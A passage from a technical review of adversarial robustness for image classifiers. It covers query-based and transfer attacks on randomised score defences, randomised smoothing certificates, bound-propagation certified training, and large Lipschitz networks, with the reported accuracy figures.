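Averaging reduces noise but not a fixed bias, so against a deterministic defence it only wastes queries. Javeri and colleagues' adaptive tests show this on a vision transformer for ImageNet. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 24.0% for the version with ten-fold averaging and 30.1% for the one that switches direction. They report 30.1% as the worst case, although the ordinary attack succeeded more often.

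An attacker has other ways to remove a bias. They can solve the equation of the dashed line for the true margin, as above. Gradient confusion depends on a Jacobian that the attacker can't see, but a substitute network might approximate it well enough. Averaging over different nearby images, as in the attack on k-WTA, could also cancel part of a bias that changes from point to point. Javeri and colleagues tried neither a substitute network nor this averaging, so their results don't show how many queries a well-designed attack would need.

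### Protection measured in queries

Random logit scaling, the dashed line and gradient confusion all preserve the predicted label, so they don't move the decision boundary. An attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack with no more queries than it would take against the undefended model, so these defences can't raise the number of queries needed beyond that. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has little effect on label-only attacks, Fu and colleagues place such attacks outside the scope of theirs, and Javeri and colleagues didn't test them.

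Returning only labels makes a service just as hard to attack without any of these methods, so they are useful only when customers need scores. But the methods distort those scores. Random scaling by a factor between 0.5 and 10 raised the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.7% to 4.0%. Gradient confusion changed the ImageNet probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, more than the 0.5 allowed in its search.

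Extra queries matter more if the service can recognise an attack and cut it off. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), earlier detectors flag queries that resemble each other too closely, and adaptive attackers evade them by spacing their queries further apart within the perturbation ball. The paper proposes examining how a whole series of queries is connected, because attack queries form a more organised pattern than ordinary ones. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that forcing an attacker to repeat queries makes detection easier, but they don't test the combination.

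Transfer attacks avoid most of these queries because the attacker submits only the finished image. A defence that preserves every label can't stop them. Khan and colleagues concede this for output noise and say that resisting them requires changes to how networks are trained and designed. If the weights leak, an attacker can run the network without the altered scores and follow its true gradient. When Khan and colleagues left the output noise in place, an attacker with the weights could still average it away with a small number of samples.

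## What can be guaranteed for a discontinuous model

The accuracy figures for k-WTA, the 0-1 loss networks and the randomised defences are all upper estimates, and only a certificate can guarantee robustness. Discontinuities rule out certificates that need a Lipschitz bound on the network itself, but other kinds can still be used.

### A majority vote under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. The new classifier outputs the class that f would choose most often if someone added fresh Gaussian noise to the image again and again:

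g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + σZ) = c ),

where Z is a list of independent standard Gaussian values, one for each pixel value, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Let p be the probability of the winning class. If p is above 1/2, Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal function.

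Suppose σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and f classifies 90% of noisy copies of the image correctly. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.64. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 · ε, or 55.4ε, so the certificate covers every change of up to 0.0116 per value, just under 3/255. It also covers a change of 163 brightness levels to a single value. Covering the usual 8/255 on every value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and at this σ, f would have to classify 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly.

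### Why the base classifier may jump

The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud, and for any fixed change δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The theorem's proof assumes nothing about f except that it outputs the winning class A on a share p of the first cloud. It then finds the smallest share of the second cloud that A could have.

The worst possible f outputs A at points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. The ratio of the two densities at a point u is a constant times exp(δ·u/σ²), so it depends only on how far u lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore divides the space with a flat cut at right angles to δ and outputs A on the side away from the shift. Its share of votes for A in the second cloud is

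Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the shares are as follows.

| ℓ2 length of the change | Smallest possible share of votes for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 41% |

The argument compares volumes and doesn't use slopes, so f can jump anywhere and can even be random. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that covers any function whose only values are 0 and 1 and doesn't require Gaussian noise. Averaging turns the jumps into slopes. If the noise is Gaussian, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, which is a Lipschitz bound that the base classifier lacks.

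The earlier threshold network fails once the average change along a hidden pattern reaches 4/255, but PGD, a gradient attack, finds no adversarial example in the ball of radius 8/255. If the same rule holds for changes of any size, noise with σ = 0.5 crosses the threshold in 4.1% of draws. The vote share is then 95.9%, and smoothing certifies a radius of 0.87, or 4/255 per value, which is exactly the distance at which the network fails. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius is exact in this way for every two-class linear classifier, and that smoothing doesn't change such a classifier's answers.

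For other classifiers, the radius can greatly understate how robust the classifier is. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, but Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and has a radius arbitrarily close to zero. A small radius is therefore not evidence that an adversarial example exists nearby.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

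1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the candidate, the lower bound on p is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, slightly below the 0.64 that p = 0.9 would give. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius is only 0.56. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies a radius of no more than 3.8σ.

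The 0.1% failure probability applies to each image, so a few certificates in a large test set may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. At 99.9% confidence, it lowers a certified accuracy of 61% on 10,000 images by about 0.2 percentage points and a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images by about one point.

A defence that only adds noise and returns one answer has no such guarantee. In the example with p = 0.9, a single noisy answer is wrong 10% of the time without any attack, and an attacker can keep trying. The certificate applies only to the vote. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, likewise attributes the certificate to the smoothed classifier rather than the network inside it.

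In everyday use, a service can take far fewer samples and abstain when no class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius that pushes the vote close to 50%, so that the classifier usually abstains. The certificate rules out a wrong class, up to the stated failure probability, but not an abstention.

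Diffusion purifiers can also be part of a certified system. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) puts a ready-made diffusion denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier and treats the pair as f. Voting over 100,000 noisy copies of each input on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet gave the pair the best certified ℓ2 robustness at the time on both datasets.

### What smoothing costs

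Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
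| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and none of these classifiers does so for more than 14% of images. The TRADES network from the same year kept 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at almost the same ℓ∞ radius, but this is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1.0, if spread evenly, changes each by only 0.66/255, less than one brightness level. They argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so a 224 × 224 image can take four times as much noise as a 56 × 56 version. The ℓ2 radius can then grow fourfold too, so the certified change per pixel, though small, need not shrink just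 because resolution rises.

The base classifier also has to work on noisy images, which usually means training it on them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results for uniform noise, which gives certificates for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the pixel changes. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 69.8% with noise in training and 10.2% without it, about the level of random guessing. A k-WTA network could also serve as f, but its jumps would not enlarge the radius, which depends only on how often the network is right under noise.

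Certification takes a lot of computation. On a graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, whereas a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6% at a radius of 0.25 and 6.1% at 0.5, but its method evaluates a network 100 million to a billion times per image.

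Two proposals from 2026 reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports nearly ten times faster certification and higher certified accuracy. It calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linearised copy of the network. This may not be safe for a discontinuous network, since a linearised copy of the threshold network would be flat and predict a unanimous vote. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote counts, so that one pass replaces thousands of samples. It then lowers the predictions by a margin set with conformal calibration, which normally limits the error rate over images similar to those used for calibration. This is a weaker guarantee than a bound for each image.

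### Certificates from bounds on each layer

Some methods give certificates without random sampling. They bound the output of every unit, layer by layer, over all the images in the perturbation ball. The simplest, interval bound propagation (IBP), stores a lower and an upper bound for each unit. It can handle discontinuous activations such as the sign function. If a sign unit's score stays between 0.4 and 2.0, its output is always +1. If the range includes zero, IBP uses −1 and +1 as the bounds on the output.

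IBP gives loose bounds because it ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose two identical units both range from 0 to 2. Their difference is always 0, but IBP only bounds it between −2 and 2. Tighter methods enclose each ReLU between straight lines and follow these dependencies back to the image. Researchers call all such methods convex relaxations because they replace the possible values of a unit with a larger convex set.

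Even a robust network may get few certificates if its bounds are loose. Certified training therefore minimises the loss computed from the bounds. Tighter bounds usually don't improve this training, although they should. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network on MNIST with five relaxations at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They rated a relaxation as tighter if it could certify more on one fixed network.

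| Relaxation | Tightness | Bounds jump as the weights change | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | No | Low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | Yes | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | High | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | Yes | High | 70.2% |

The comparison between IBP and hBox shows that the problem is the optimiser. Jovanović and colleagues point out that hBox is tighter than IBP on every network, so the best possible weights for hBox certify at least as many images as the best for IBP, but gradient descent didn't find those weights.

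A jump in the bound can mislead training that follows the bound's slope. For example, two identical units, ReLU(x + w) with x between −1 and 1, always have a difference of 0. While w is below 1, hBox bounds the two units separately, and its lower bound on the difference is −1 − w. Once w reaches 1, both units are always active, so hBox cancels them and the bound jumps from −2 to 0. Just before the jump, lowering w raises the bound, so training that follows the slope moves w away from the better solution.

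DeepZ does badly even though it has no jumps, so jumps are not the only obstacle. Jovanović and colleagues attribute its poor results to sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as a function of the first layer's weights. They measure sensitivity by the degree of the polynomials in a formula for the bounds. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, this degree is 1 for IBP and hBox but can reach 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN. A function of such high degree can have many poor local optima.

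To isolate the effect of jumps, they also loosened IBP artificially. One version widens every interval by a fixed amount ω at each end. The others widen each end by an amount between 0 and ω that jumps F times per unit of the bound. The jumping versions are always tighter than the continuous one, so they should do better unless the jumps make optimisation harder.

| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
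|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| F = 1 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| F = 100 | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| F = 1,000 | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

Small jumps did no harm, even when there were many of them. With a few large jumps, the benefit of the tighter bounds outweighed the harm from the jumps. With many large jumps, training failed. A network can reach 11.3% accuracy by always answering "1", the most common digit.

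### Smoothing the loss in the weights

Balauca and colleagues tackle this problem with Gaussian loss smoothing, which averages the training loss over random changes to the weights. Their gradient-free version uses an algorithm called policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE). One step goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 random changes to the weights, each the size of the whole weight vector.
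2. For each change e, compute the loss at θ + e and at θ − e.
3. Multiply e by the difference between the two losses, and add up the results.
4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the sum.

The differences include any jump in the loss between the two points, so on average their sum points along the true gradient of the smoothed loss. A faster version, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), instead averages the ordinary gradients at the changed weights, and two samples per step are enough.

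Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not provably follow the smoothed loss when the original loss jumps. In the earlier one-neuron example, the averaged gradients had the wrong sign near the jump. If the loss is a continuous function plus a staircase, RGS follows only the continuous part and ends up near that part's minimum. That point may or may not be a good minimum of the whole loss. With more weights, some losses can't be split this way, and the result then depends on the starting point.

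This gap in the theory affects only training. A separate verifier checks the trained network, and its certificates are valid regardless of the training method.

Balauca and colleagues estimate that training a five-layer network on MNIST takes 40 processor hours per pass through the data with PGPE, compared with one hour for RGS. PGPE also explores only as many directions per step as it has pairs of samples. In one test on MNIST, using 1,024 samples per step instead of 64 raised certified accuracy from 94.1% to 94.5%, and training time from 88 to 1,192 processor hours. But PGPE needs no gradient, so it can train on bounds that have none. On a network with 1,100 weights, training with one such bound, α-CROWN, reached 85.2% certified accuracy, compared with 82.5% for IBP and 68.5% for DeepPoly with ordinary gradients.

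The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN. MTL-IBP is a leading method that combines IBP with adversarial training.

| Network | IBP | MTL-IBP | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly with PGPE | DeepPoly with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 6,800 weights | 37.7% | – | 36.7% | 39.0% | 41.1% |
| 5 layers, 281,000 weights | 45.4% | 53.8% | 53.2% | – | 54.9% |
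| 5 layers, 1.25 million weights | – | 56.4% | – | – | 59.3% |
| 7 layers, 17.2 million weights | 56.0% | 63.2% | – | – | – |

On the same network, smoothing made the tight relaxation the best choice. The 1.25-million-weight network trained with RGS also kept 61.2% accuracy under attack, so its robust accuracy lies between 59.3% and 61.2%. MTL-IBP still has the highest figure in the table, because DeepPoly takes too much computation for the seven-layer network.

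At a radius of 8/255 the advantage disappeared, and on the five-layer network RGS certified 25.3% of images compared with 29.1% for IBP. Starting RGS from IBP's weights raised this to 29.3%, just below the 29.6% for MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues suggest that training at large radii needs the strong regularisation that loose bounds impose.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy depends on the distance measure, the radius and the type of guarantee, so there is no single record. For the ℓ∞ distance, researchers still work with fairly small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet.

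Better verifiers can also raise the figures without retraining. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports ℓ2 certificates for 2% to 11.5% more images than an earlier verifier, SDP-CROWN, with a similar amount of computation. When the new verifier also splits difficult cases into smaller ones, its results on most test networks come close to the upper limit set by PGD attacks.

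The largest certified networks have a Lipschitz bound K by design, and dividing the true class's lead by K gives the certified radius, as in the two-pixel example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this certificate needs only one pass through the network. It also has no failure probability. A small K is hard to get, however. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a valid K, but ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network as a whole never stretches distances that much.

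Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by using layers that never increase distances. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect their inputs. The layers shift parts of the image sideways, up or down instead of applying ordinary convolutions. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

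With this design, they trained networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and accuracy kept improving as the networks grew. They also report the best results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, both for certified accuracy and for accuracy on unaltered images. But a network with k-WTA or sign activations can't get this kind of certificate and has to rely on smoothing or bounds such as IBP.
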